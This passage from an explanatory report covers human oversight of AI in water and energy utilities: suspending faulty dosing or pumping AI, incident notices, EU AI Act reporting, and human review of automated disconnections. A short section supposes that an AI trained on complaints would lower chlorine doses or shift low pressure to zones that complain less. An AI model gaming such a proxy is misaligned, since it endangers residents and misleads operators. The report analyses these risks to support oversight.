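| Suspend at once, untested fallback | 50% | 6 | 3,000 m³ |
| Suspend at once, tested fallback | 5% | 1 | 50 m³ |
| Leave the AI on for a hand-held test | 10% | 0.25 | 25 m³ |

Suspending the AI cuts the expected volume by 98% if the fallback has been tested, but is worse than leaving the AI on for a day if the fallback is untested. Manual dosing isn't necessarily safe just because people do it. At Pembury, the Drinking Water Inspectorate found that the dose didn't follow the flow and depended on a single injector prone to blockages.

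The last row supports waiting, but only if the test takes minutes. If the test shows a fault, staff still have to use the fallback, which adds about 5 cubic metres to the expected total. At night, when the on-call operator needs 45 minutes to reach the plant, the wait grows to an hour and the 25 cubic metres become 100. Suspending the AI remotely is then the better choice. If the report concerns an earlier event, a normal reading doesn't rule out a fault in the AI, because the dose may have returned to normal since.

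Suspending the AI over a false alarm usually costs the utility little. If the AI saves $130 a day on chemicals and seven false alarms a year each keep it off for three days, the utility loses $2,730 a year. It could easily spend more than that on bottled water during one boil-water notice. A better objection to suspension is that anyone could shut down the AI by sending false complaints. That is a reason to restart it promptly once checks find no problem, and false shutdowns matter much less if the fallback works well.

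These numbers support a rule for urgent reports. The operator suspends the AI without needing a manager's permission, unless an independent test can rule out the suspected fault within 15 minutes. For serious reports, the utility can often let the AI keep making suggestions while a person approves each one.

Gas and electricity utilities can make the same comparison, but their fallbacks differ. A gas pressure regulator can hold a fixed pressure without AI, so suspending the AI carries little risk. Suspending an electricity demand forecast just before the evening peak is riskier if the control room has no other forecast.

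### One incident, hour by hour

At the example utility, a second AI schedules the pumps. One Monday it causes low pressure in Zone 7, which is one of the city's 10 zones and has 4,000 connections serving 10,000 people.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4:00 p.m. | The AI stops a pump to avoid expensive electricity. It expects Zone 7 to draw water through another main. |
| 4:25 | Pressure in Zone 7 falls below 20 pounds per square inch. |
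| 4:30 | The first customer reports brown water and a weak flow. |
| 5:05 | The fourth report sets off the zone alert. |
| 5:15 | The investigator finds no burst main or flushing, but sees the stopped pump in the AI's log. |
| 5:20 | The operator suspends the pumping AI. Conventional control restarts the pump slowly, to avoid stirring up more sediment. |
| 5:35 | Pressure rises above 20. |
| 6:00 | A crew reads a pressure logger on a hydrant. Pressure was below 20 for 70 minutes. The crew measures chlorine and takes samples for E. coli. |
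| 6:10 | The water-quality manager phones the state's drinking-water office and the health department. |
| 7:00 | The utility tells everyone in Zone 7 to boil their water. |
| 9:30 | Another crew finds a closed valve on the second main. The network map shows it as open. |
| Tuesday, 8:00 p.m. | The laboratory finds no E. coli. A crew took a second set of samples that afternoon. |
| Wednesday, 8:00 p.m. | The second set is also clear. The state agrees that the utility can lift the notice. |

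The operator suspended the AI 40 minutes before anyone knew how far the pressure had fallen and more than four hours before anyone knew why. It acted because the pump had stopped, the water was brown and it had no other explanation. It left the chlorine AI on because two analysers at the plant agreed and the complaints came from only one zone.

Low pressure is dangerous because contaminated groundwater can enter the pipes through leaks. The manager phoned the health department without waiting for the bacteria test, which takes about a day, because people would have been drinking the water in the meantime. She gave the pressure readings, the times, the area and the number of people, and said that the utility didn't yet know the cause.

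If the state treats the pressure loss as an acute risk, the 24-hour limit runs until 6:00 p.m. on Tuesday. The utility issued its notice one hour into that period. If it had waited until the deadline, many households would have drunk the water at dinner, breakfast and lunch before the notice reached them.

The notice says which streets are affected, what happened, who is most at risk, how long to boil water, where to get bottled water and whom to call. It goes out by text and local radio. Staff also deliver it by hand to anyone known to be on home dialysis and to blocks of flats, where many tenants have no account with the utility.

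Lifting the notice doesn't mean that the AI can restart. The utility first requires that:

- staff have opened the valve and corrected the map;
- the AI, given Monday's data and the corrected map, proposes a schedule that keeps the pressure safe;
- the controller now refuses any pump stop that would take a zone below its minimum pressure;
- the operations manager has signed the restart and told every shift.

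The third condition is the most important, because the next closed valve may also be missing from the map.

### Late warning at Camelford, 1988

A delivery error that involved no AI contaminated the water around Camelford, in Cornwall, on 6 July 1988. A relief tanker driver, working unsupervised at the unstaffed Lowermoor treatment works, emptied 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate solution, a coagulant, into the wrong tank. It was the chlorine contact tank, which water passes through just before entering the supply. The Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government, estimates that about 20,000 people were affected.

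In *The Lowermoor Water Incident*, the Cornwall and Isles of Scilly Health Authority reports that a water authority officer phoned on 7 July to say that a failed lime pump had made the water acidic and that dilution would solve the problem. The explanation was plausible because the pump was unreliable (Marsh, 2023, *Public Water Supply Contamination*). In a second message on 12 July, the water authority reported a brief peak of 40 milligrams of aluminium per litre and said that the incident was over. A private sample from the early hours of 7 July, which came to light only in December, contained 620 milligrams per litre, when the European limit was 0.2.

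Meanwhile, the water authority told people the water was safe to drink. Gerrard Neale, the local member of parliament, said its board knew exactly what had happened by the middle of the following week and decided not to tell the public, to avoid causing alarm (Hansard, 1990). The health authority received confirmation only on 8 August, 33 days after the delivery. Marsh puts the delay at nearly 16 days, but the health authority is better placed to know when it heard.

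The official inquiry published its report on 15 August. Neale told Parliament that it had revealed gross lapses of security: the driver's key fitted every padlock on the site, and the tanks had no signs. A minister later called the inquiry independent, although its author, John Lawrence, sat on the water authority's board. A utility that wants people to believe an inquiry's findings should choose an investigator from outside.

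The delay also meant that by the end of July it was too late to usefully measure metals in people's bodies. Few people had been ill enough to see a doctor, though pharmacists had noticed more customers asking for remedies. When the government's toxicology advice arrived in late August, many residents didn't believe it. BBC News' *Camelford water poisoning* reports that an expert review later found lasting harm unlikely, while a coroner said the contamination might have contributed to one woman's death.

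The water authority did flush the mains promptly, overnight on 6 July. This greatly reduced the contamination but, according to the Committee on Toxicity, also stirred up old deposits of iron and manganese. Telling people that night not to drink the water would have protected them from both. The officer who phoned on 7 July could have reported the acidity, said that the lime pump was only a suspected cause, and asked the health authority what to tell the public.

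### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the outcomes below.

| Outcome | Latest report |
|---|---|
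| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

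A utility that only uses the system must immediately tell the provider about the incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it has to make the Article 73 report itself. The reporting deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so if a utility waits 12 days to tell the provider, only three days of the 15-day limit may remain.

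act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists a five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days. Article 73 contains none of these. They match the EU's voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI models, so a utility shouldn't copy them into a dosing contract as legal duties.

The Zone 7 incident would probably not count as a serious incident under Article 73 of the AI Act, because nobody became seriously ill and staff reversed the disruption within two hours. An American utility might have to warn 10,000 people about an event that a European supplier need not report under the Act. Article 73 reports go to authorities rather than the public, so they can't replace a warning under drinking-water law.

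DLA Piper (2025) observes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or vague. The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance, but published only a draft and a reporting template, on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The consultation closed on 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025), but the Commission does not appear to have published it. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its duties for water and energy suppliers most likely start in December 2027, when the postponed rules for those systems take effect.

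Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes one system and one cause, a gap that matters to utilities with more than one AI. At the example utility, the pumping AI might raise the flow to 1,500 cubic metres an hour while the dosing AI holds chlorine at its usual 1.0. The earlier CT calculation showed that this is too little chlorine at that flow. Each system would have done what its designer intended, so each supplier could say that its product didn't malfunction. The utility should investigate the combined effect itself and notify both suppliers.

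### Notices between supplier and utility

Suppliers often learn about a fault before most of their customers do. When the example utility rejected a bad dose from model version 4.2 because of air in a sample pipe, every other plant running that version could have had the same problem. A contract should therefore require notices in both directions:

- The utility tells the supplier about any urgent fault the same day, with the model version, the inputs and the log.
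- The supplier phones every customer using the same version within 24 hours of learning about a fault that could affect safety, even if it hasn't found the cause.
- The supplier doesn't change the model remotely without the utility's consent.
- Neither side can use a confidentiality clause to stop the other from telling a regulator, a health authority or another utility.

These times are suggestions, but some European deadlines for security problems are already law. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products, including those already on the market, to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A full notification must follow within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber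 vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must also inform affected users. These rules don't cover dosing errors that don't affect security, so the contract still has to cover them.

If a provider fixes a fault quickly, it can interfere with the investigation. Under Article 73, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suspending the AI and saving a copy of the model protects people and preserves the evidence.

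### Why complaints shouldn't retrain the model

After an incident, a supplier may offer to train the model directly on customers' complaints. This could be dangerous for chlorine dosing. Customers can taste too much chlorine but not too little, so a model trained to reduce complaints would keep lowering the dose.

Uneven reporting causes a different error. In the earlier example, 8% of affected homes call in one zone and 2% in another. A pumping AI could therefore cut complaints by 75% by moving low pressure from the first zone to the second, without reducing the number of homes with weak showers.

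People can also send false reports, by mistake or to manipulate the system, and many genuine complaints have causes outside the model. In Zone 7, the AI's plan was sensible given its map, but the map was wrong. Retraining it on those complaints might teach it to keep that pump running all evening, which would hide the closed valve and waste electricity once a crew opened it.

A safer route starts with verified cases. An engineer confirms the actual dose or pressure by independent measurement, rules out faults in sensors, valves and maps, and records what the AI should have done. The example utility might collect a few dozen such cases a year, compared with about 105,000 chlorine settings. These are too few to train on alone, but they make good tests. The utility should withhold some of them from the supplier, and add random samples to the tests from ordinary days and from neighbourhoods that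 rarely complain.

The supplier then trains the new version away from the plant, and the utility replays past data through the old and new versions. The new version has to get the verified cases right without doing worse in other conditions, such as floods and cold spells. Cases from past incidents stay in the test permanently so that the utility notices if a later update brings back an old fault.

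If the new version passes, it returns in stages:

1. It proposes doses that nobody uses, and an engineer compares them with the doses the plant needed.
2. Operators approve each change before it takes effect.
3. It acts alone within narrow limits, on staffed shifts only.
4. It returns to its normal limits.

The first stage should last long enough for the utility to estimate how often settings are unsafe. If none of 3,000 settings is unsafe, the utility can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. At 288 settings a day, that takes about ten and a half days. In practice the stage needs to be longer, because settings made five minutes apart are usually alike and the utility learns little from ten dry days about how the model handles a storm.

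Monitoring continues after the last stage. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* summarises advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency, which recommends continuous indicators with automatic alerts and regular accuracy tests. One reason is that training data become outdated, so a model trained on three mild winters may be wrong in a cold one.

### Measuring the response

Four measures show whether reports lead to action. Each needs a strict definition, because otherwise a utility can easily improve the figure without improving the service.

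| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | From first contact to a reply from a person | Automatic replies make it look like seconds |
| Time to protect | From the first report until people are no longer exposed or have received a warning | Starting the clock at confirmation hides the wait |
| Share of reports answered | Reporters who learned what the utility found, divided by all reporters | Leaving out anonymous reports and people without accounts |
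| Repeat faults | Faults that return within a year of closure, divided by all closed faults | Recording the same cause under a new name |

In Zone 7, the pressure recovered 65 minutes after the first call, but people could still have been drinking contaminated water until the notice went out. The time to protect, measured from the first call to the notice, was therefore 150 minutes. The utility could have reported 60 minutes if it had measured from when the crew read the logger.

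Average response times hide the slowest cases, which matter most. If staff protect people within 20 minutes in 19 urgent cases and take ten hours in the twentieth, the median is 20 minutes and the mean is 49. A regulator could not learn from either figure that one neighbourhood waited ten hours, so the utility should also publish its slowest case. It should compare response times between neighbourhoods, and between tenants and account holders.

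An anonymous report still counts as unanswered until the utility responds, which it can do by posting its findings in the building or on its website.

Repeat faults are the best evidence of whether corrections work. If 6 of 40 closed faults (15%) return within a year, an engineer should reopen all six together to look for a shared cause. If a correction is a recurring task, such as Pembury's jar tests, the utility should also count missed dates, because they can show that the correction is lapsing before the fault returns.

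## Human review of automated decisions about a household's supply

In human review, a person reconsiders an automated decision about a household and changes it if it was wrong. A household due to lose its water tomorrow needs this review, because repairing the faulty system won't help it. Human review matters most for four kinds of decision: scoring households in arrears (behind on their bills), choosing which of them to disconnect, switching them to prepayment meters, and keeping the register of customers who need extra protection.

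### AI and ordinary automation

Software has helped with all four decisions for years, but much of it isn't AI because it follows fixed rules, such as listing every account more than 60 days late. A model that predicts which customers won't pay is AI. A reviewer can check a fixed rule in a minute but may have no way to work out how a model reached its score.

| Decision | Ordinary automation | What AI could do | What is documented |
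|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears score | Counts days late and money owed | Predict who will pay | Automated credit scores have blocked phone contracts; little is public about utility debt |
| Disconnection list | Lists every account above a set debt | Rank whom to cut off first | Large numbers of disconnections, with no AI in the best-known case |
| Prepayment switching | Sends a command to a smart meter | Choose which customers to switch | Serious failures in Britain, with no mention of AI |
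| Register of vulnerable customers | Stores a box that an agent ticked | Search call notes and meter readings for signs of need | Staff who didn't ask the right questions or keep proper records |

Utilities may be using AI even where the last column has gaps. Most of the US states with the highest shutoff rates don't require companies to disclose how many homes they disconnect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning how a company chose those homes.

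A model trained on past disconnections could also repeat the patterns in them. *Assessing demographic vulnerability and weather impacts on utility disconnections in California* used data from four of the state's largest utilities. Postcodes with more Black and Hispanic households, or more households with young children, had higher disconnection rates even after the researchers adjusted for the usual explanations.

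### What losing supply does to health

*Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*, a review of the research, reports that shutoffs and power cuts in extreme weather cause heat stress and hypothermia, and that people with heart, lung or kidney disease often need medical care when they lose power. The people most at risk may also be more likely to face disconnection. *Addressing energy insecurity* found that American households relying on an electronic medical device had higher odds of receiving a disconnection notice.

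Jowers, Timmins and colleagues (2021), in *Housing Precarity & the COVID-19 Pandemic*, used daily infections and deaths in 3,141 US counties from March to November 2020 to compare places that banned water and electricity disconnections with places that didn't. They compared counties in the same state and week, so that state mask orders and testing policies couldn't explain the difference. They estimated that local bans reduced COVID-19 infections by 4.4% and deaths by 7.4%, and that bans in every county from the start would have reduced them by 8.7% and 14.8%. A plausible reason is that people without water can't wash their hands properly, and people who leave a home without power may crowd in with relatives.

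The comparison can't rule out other differences between counties. A county that banned disconnections may have introduced its own mask rule at about the same time, and the study's estimate for the ban would then include some of the mask rule's effect. The study is also a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed when it came out.

Zhang, Warner and Grant (2021), in *Water Shutoff Moratoria Lowered COVID-19 Infection and Death Across U.S. States*, studied only water shutoffs, in 50 states over 259 days. When a state had a ban on shutoffs, the daily growth rate was 0.235% lower for infections and 0.135% lower for deaths. But bans and mask mandates were in force together on 28% of the days studied, so the researchers couldn't fully separate their effects, and they didn't control for stay-at-home orders or eviction bans. They also cite Jowers and colleagues for the claim that bans on utility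 disconnections cut infections by 14% and deaths by 40%, but those figures are the earlier paper's estimates for a nationwide ban on evictions, so they aren't evidence about disconnections.

A utility can't use either study to estimate how many people fall ill after disconnections in an ordinary year. In Detroit, Plum, Moxley and Zervos examined 37,441 diagnoses of water-related illness at Henry Ford Hospital in 2015 and early 2016. Patients who lived on a block with shutoffs were 1.55 times as likely to have such an illness, after the researchers allowed for socioeconomic differences, according to Bridge Michigan's *Are Detroit water shutoffs and illnesses related?* The hospital's spokeswoman warned that the study wasn't conclusive, because the city had supplied data by block instead of by address (Michigan Public's *Organizers, health professionals to examine how water shutoffs can affect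 Detroiters' health*, 2017). Some patients on blocks with shutoffs may therefore have had running water throughout.

A storm allows a fairer comparison, since unpaid bills don't determine who loses power. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared 231 Texas nursing homes that lost power or water in the storm with the other 943. It linked losing power or water to a 0.13% higher mortality rate, with a 95% interval of 0.03% to 0.23%. Unlike someone who lives alone, nursing home residents have staff who can move them or fetch water.

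### Stephanie Pullman, 2018

In September 2018, Stephanie Pullman, a 72-year-old from Sun City West, near Phoenix, Arizona, paid $125 of a $176 electricity bill, according to Associated Press (2019). In a case that involved no AI, Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest electric utility, cut off her power over the remaining $51 on a day when the temperature reached 107°F (42°C), and she died. She had heart disease, and the medical examiner's report gave the cause of death as "environmental heat exposure", according to SAN's *As electric bills rise, more states ban disconnections in dangerous weather* (2025).

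Phoenix New Times found that Arizona's rules listed only three situations in which a utility couldn't disconnect a customer in debt, and that the rules didn't address summer heat. APS disconnected customers for nonpayment more than 110,000 times that year, or about 300 times a day, according to *Arizona Corporation Commission Makes Decision on New Power Disconnection Rules*.

The public learned of Pullman's death nine months later, in June 2019. Within a week the state's regulator, the Arizona Corporation Commission, voted unanimously to ban residential electricity disconnections from 1 June to 15 October. In a 43-page report on the case, the commission said it could not determine whether APS had broken any rules, according to Phoenix New Times' *CorpComm 'Cannot Determine' If APS Broke Rules Cutting Stephanie Pullman's Power*. The commission made the ban permanent in 2022, according to Observer-Reporter's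 *An Arizona woman died after her power was cut*.

The Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC reminds ratepayers of utility disconnection ban during extreme heat* (2024) sets out two rules that regulated utilities can now choose between. They can stop disconnections between those dates, or whenever the forecast is above 95°F (35°C). The commission's reminder for summer 2026 gave the same choice. The dates don't cover a hot week in May, but the temperature rule does if the forecast is right. Phoenix New Times (2026) reports that another APS customer in Sun City West has since died in the heat after a shutoff. APS agreed to make a payment, but the commission found no rule violation.

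A seasonal ban on disconnections, like the hard limit on a chlorine controller, protects people whatever the automated system decides. Customers on the disconnection list keep their supply without anyone having to notice that they are old or ill. Most US states limit disconnections in winter but have no similar protection in summer, according to *Electric Utility Disconnections* (2026). Human review is for dangers that don't depend on the season or weather, such as cutting off someone who uses a ventilator at home.

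### What the law counts as human involvement

A staff member who clicks "approve" on a disconnection may not count as human involvement under European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing heat or water surely qualifies. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

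The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the main reason was a factual finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The law firm Bristows says the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected.

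If staff at a European utility approve 995 of every 1,000 disconnections that a score recommends, a court could well treat the score as the decision, even though a person approved each disconnection. Agreement that high might only mean that the score is good. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* also objects that the court's judgment on scoring leaves it unclear what happens when a score is one factor among several. The utility would have a stronger case if it could show that reviewers had sometimes disagreed with the score and changed the outcome.

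A meaningful review therefore needs a reviewer who has:

- authority to stop the disconnection without asking a manager;
- the full file, including call notes, payments, past complaints and any sign of illness;
- enough time to read it;
- no penalty for disagreeing, such as a target for the number of homes disconnected.

The authorities' guidelines directly support the first two conditions. The other two follow from them, because a reviewer cannot consider all the relevant data in a few seconds and has little real authority if saying no risks a bad appraisal. Automation bias makes these last two conditions more important.

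Households also need to understand a decision before they can contest it. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. A utility could write, for example, "We would not have selected your account if you had paid $40 by 3 March." If the company claims the details are a trade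 secret, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the customer can see.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could make a fully automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026. Utilities should check whether it has become law before relying on the current text.

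The UK replaced its version in February 2026, when new rules on automated decisions took effect under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and a company judging this must consider how far profiling determined the outcome. The Act permits most such decisions if the company tells the person about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use health data, which would include disconnections checked against a register of medical needs. The sensible response is to have a person make the decision, because deleting the health data would endanger those customers. Ministers can also define meaningful human involvement by regulation, so the test may change again without a new Act.

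### Whether an arrears score measures creditworthiness

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies even when a person made the final decision, so it can help where Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. But it covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those listed as critical infrastructure. A household can therefore use it to get an explanation of a decision based on an arrears score only if the scoring system is high-risk under another Annex III category.

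If an arrears score counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, the most likely reason is the Annex III entry for systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. A utility could argue that creditworthiness concerns whether to lend someone money or offer them a contract, while an arrears score ranks existing customers who already owe money. A score that only adds up days overdue and dollars owed may not count as AI.

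The argument for including a predictive score is stronger. Such a score estimates whether a person will pay what they owe, which is close to how the court described SCHUFA's score. Under Recital 58 of the AI Act, credit scoring is high-risk because it determines access to essential services, including electricity. The utility can't use the Act's exemption for minor systems either, since it never applies to a system that profiles people.

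A utility that uses a score predicting payment to choose which households to disconnect should treat the scoring system as high-risk, although no court has settled whether it is. The utility, whether publicly or privately owned, would then have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The rules for these systems begin in December 2027, so Article 86 is unlikely to help a household before then.

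### The review procedure

A household should be able to get a review without knowing any of this law. The deadlines below are suggestions, and local rules may require more.

1. **Plain notice.** At least 14 days before disconnection, the utility says when it plans to cut off the supply, how much the household owes and how to stop it. It sends the notice by post and text in the household's language, and puts one on the building's door if tenants live there.
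2. **The reason.** The notice says whether software selected the account and which facts mattered most.
3. **An easy objection.** Anyone in the home can object by phone, text or in person, and so can a nurse or neighbour. They don't need an account number or a doctor's letter to start the review.
4. **Supply stays on.** The objection stops the disconnection automatically. If the utility has already cut off a home where someone is at risk, it reconnects the home the same day and investigates afterwards.
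5. **The decision.** Within 10 working days, a reviewer who had no part in the first decision writes to the household with the outcome, the reason and the address of the regulator or ombudsman.
6. **Correction of similar cases.** If the reviewer finds that a software update erased a household's medical record, staff look for every other record it erased.

The second step has to be specific to the household, because arrears have many causes. In *From Notice To Action*, Korb and Lee-Babineaux asked four American households facing disconnection to keep a diary on their phones. One was a homeowner with a moderate income who was going through a medical crisis, which a payment record alone would not show. Four households can't represent everyone in debt, and the study was a partnership with Uplight, which sells software to utilities.

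### How many people the review can find

Suppose the example utility's software flags 1,000 households a month for disconnection, or 2.5% of its 40,000 connections. This scale is realistic, since the economist Cicala found that utilities in Illinois sent disconnection notices to 3.4% of residential accounts each month in late 2020. Suppose also that in 30 of the 1,000 households, someone has a medical need that the utility hasn't recorded, such as home dialysis.

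1,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 33 hours
1,000 × 15 minutes = 250 hours

If a full-time reviewer works 150 hours a month, the longer review requires 1.7 full-time reviewers and the shorter one requires less than a quarter of one reviewer's time. But the need is unrecorded, so even a careful reviewer can find it only if the file contains a clue, such as an old call about water pressure for a dialysis machine.

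| Method | Staff hours a month | How many of the 30 it could find | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every file for 2 minutes | 33 | 3 | A clue is obvious in 1 file in 10 |
| Review every file for 15 minutes | 250 | 9 | A careful reader finds a clue in 3 files in 10 |
| Review a random 100 files for 15 minutes | 25 | 1 | The sample contains 3 of the 30 |
| Contact every household first | 167 | 14 | 10 minutes each; staff reach 60%, and 80% of those mention the need |
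| Contact every household, then review the files of those not reached | 267 | 18 | As above |

Staff find more people by contacting households than by doing a full file review, and in a third less time, provided they reach enough households. If they reached only 35%, they would find 8 people, slightly fewer than with the 15-minute review. Within a month, the utility can measure the share of households its own staff reach.

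The utility could protect more people by not disconnecting a home until staff have spoken to someone there. On these assumptions, 12 of the 30 people live in homes that staff don't reach, and they would keep their supply. Together with the 14 who mention their need, that protects 26. The other four speak to staff without mentioning it, so staff have to ask directly whether anyone in the home is ill or uses medical equipment.

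A utility can review a sample of its automated decisions to learn how often they are wrong. This costs little, but it protects almost nobody by itself. A regulator used a sample to test the safeguards at British Gas, one of Britain's largest energy suppliers.

### Forced prepayment meters in Britain

A household with a prepayment meter pays for gas or electricity in advance, and the supply stops when the credit runs out. Suppliers call this "self-disconnection", which implies a choice even when the customer has no money. Until February 2023, British Gas installed these meters in indebted customers' homes under court warrants. It could also switch a smart meter to prepayment remotely.

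The rules already required suppliers to look for signs of vulnerability, use prepayment only where it was safe and reasonably practicable, and avoid warrants that would severely traumatise someone with an existing mental health condition. Ofgem opened an investigation into British Gas in February 2023 and commissioned the accountants PwC to examine a random sample of 383 of the 202,617 cases from the previous five years. Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026) reports the results and doesn't mention AI.

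| What PwC found | Cases out of 383 |
|---|---|
| A prepayment meter where it wasn't safe and reasonably practicable | 40 (10.4%) |
| No evidence of an adequate attempt to identify vulnerability | 32 (8.4%) |
| A warrant pursued despite risk markers, without an adequate risk assessment | 23 (6.0%) |
| A breach of the duty to treat customers fairly | Almost 20% |

Ofgem considered it reasonable to apply the results to all the cases. At a rate of 10.4%, about 21,000 cases would be unsafe, with a 95% interval of roughly 16,000 to 28,000. Citizens Advice, a charity that had exposed the practice, said many people went without heat in midwinter because they couldn't afford to top up.

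In the 23 warrant cases, the company had a record of the risk and went ahead anyway, which is the clearest warning for anyone who plans to rely on a register of vulnerable customers. Some staff also lacked the means to review a case properly. They enforced default limits on emergency credit and had unclear guidance on when to escalate a request. Many accounts had such poor records that PwC couldn't judge whether anyone had properly considered safety.

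An external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021 had already identified some of these failings. British Gas took some action, but Ofgem found that it did not do enough until the investigation began. A regulator that had read only the policies would have missed the problem, so regulators should also ask utilities for the results of a recent random sample and check some of the files themselves.

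British Gas capped its contacts with self-disconnecting customers at four a year, and its monitoring did not use the extra detail that smart meters provide. More automation might have helped here, because a simple program could alert staff to phone a home that has used no electricity for two cold days. Another supplier, OVO, agreed to pay £7 million into Ofgem's redress fund and £3.4 million to some of its highest-risk and registered customers after an investigation into how it monitored prepayment use (Ofgem's *OVO Energy*).

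Ofgem announced that British Gas had accepted that it fell short and had agreed to pay £20 million into the same fund. Eight other suppliers had already paid a combined £73.6 million after a wider review, according to AJ Bell's *Centrica's British Gas owes £20 million in redress after Ofgem probe*. Ofgem introduced stricter rules in November 2023.

### Cost and unpaid bills

Utilities have a serious argument against making disconnection harder. The trade body Energy UK estimates that British households' energy debt could exceed £7 billion by the end of 2026, according to a company statement in DirectorsTalk's *Ofgem closes British Gas prepayment meter investigation* (2026). Other customers, including poor households that go without other things to pay on time, eventually pay for much of the debt that a utility can't recover. A long ban on disconnection can also leave people owing more when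 it ends. Jowers and colleagues acknowledge that most of the pandemic bans only delayed disconnection.

This argument is much weaker against a review that lasts two weeks. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $10, so reviewing 1,000 households a month costs $10,000. If 100 of them object and each uses another $2 of water a day for 14 days, that adds $2,800. The total of $12,800 is 32 cents a month for each of the example utility's connections. A larger company would need more reviewers, but the number would still be feasible. APS, a utility with 1.1 million residential customers, made 110,000 disconnections in 2018, and giving each a 15-minute review would have taken about 15 full-time staff.

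If the utility set a minimum debt of $100 for disconnection, it would have fewer cases to review, and a customer in Pullman's position would keep her power.

The rule against disconnecting customers whom staff haven't reached is harder to defend on cost, because some will learn not to answer the phone. The utility could send someone to the door after three failed calls and refer the case to an independent reviewer if nobody answers. It could also reduce a household's water flow instead of stopping it. Zhang and colleagues note that some European countries guarantee households a minimum supply.

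A supplier can recover money without disconnecting the household. British Gas says it has matched the payments of more than 16,000 customers under its "You Pay, We Pay" scheme, at a cost of £12.7 million, or a little under £800 each. The company gives up part of the debt, but the customer pays some of it and keeps the heating on.
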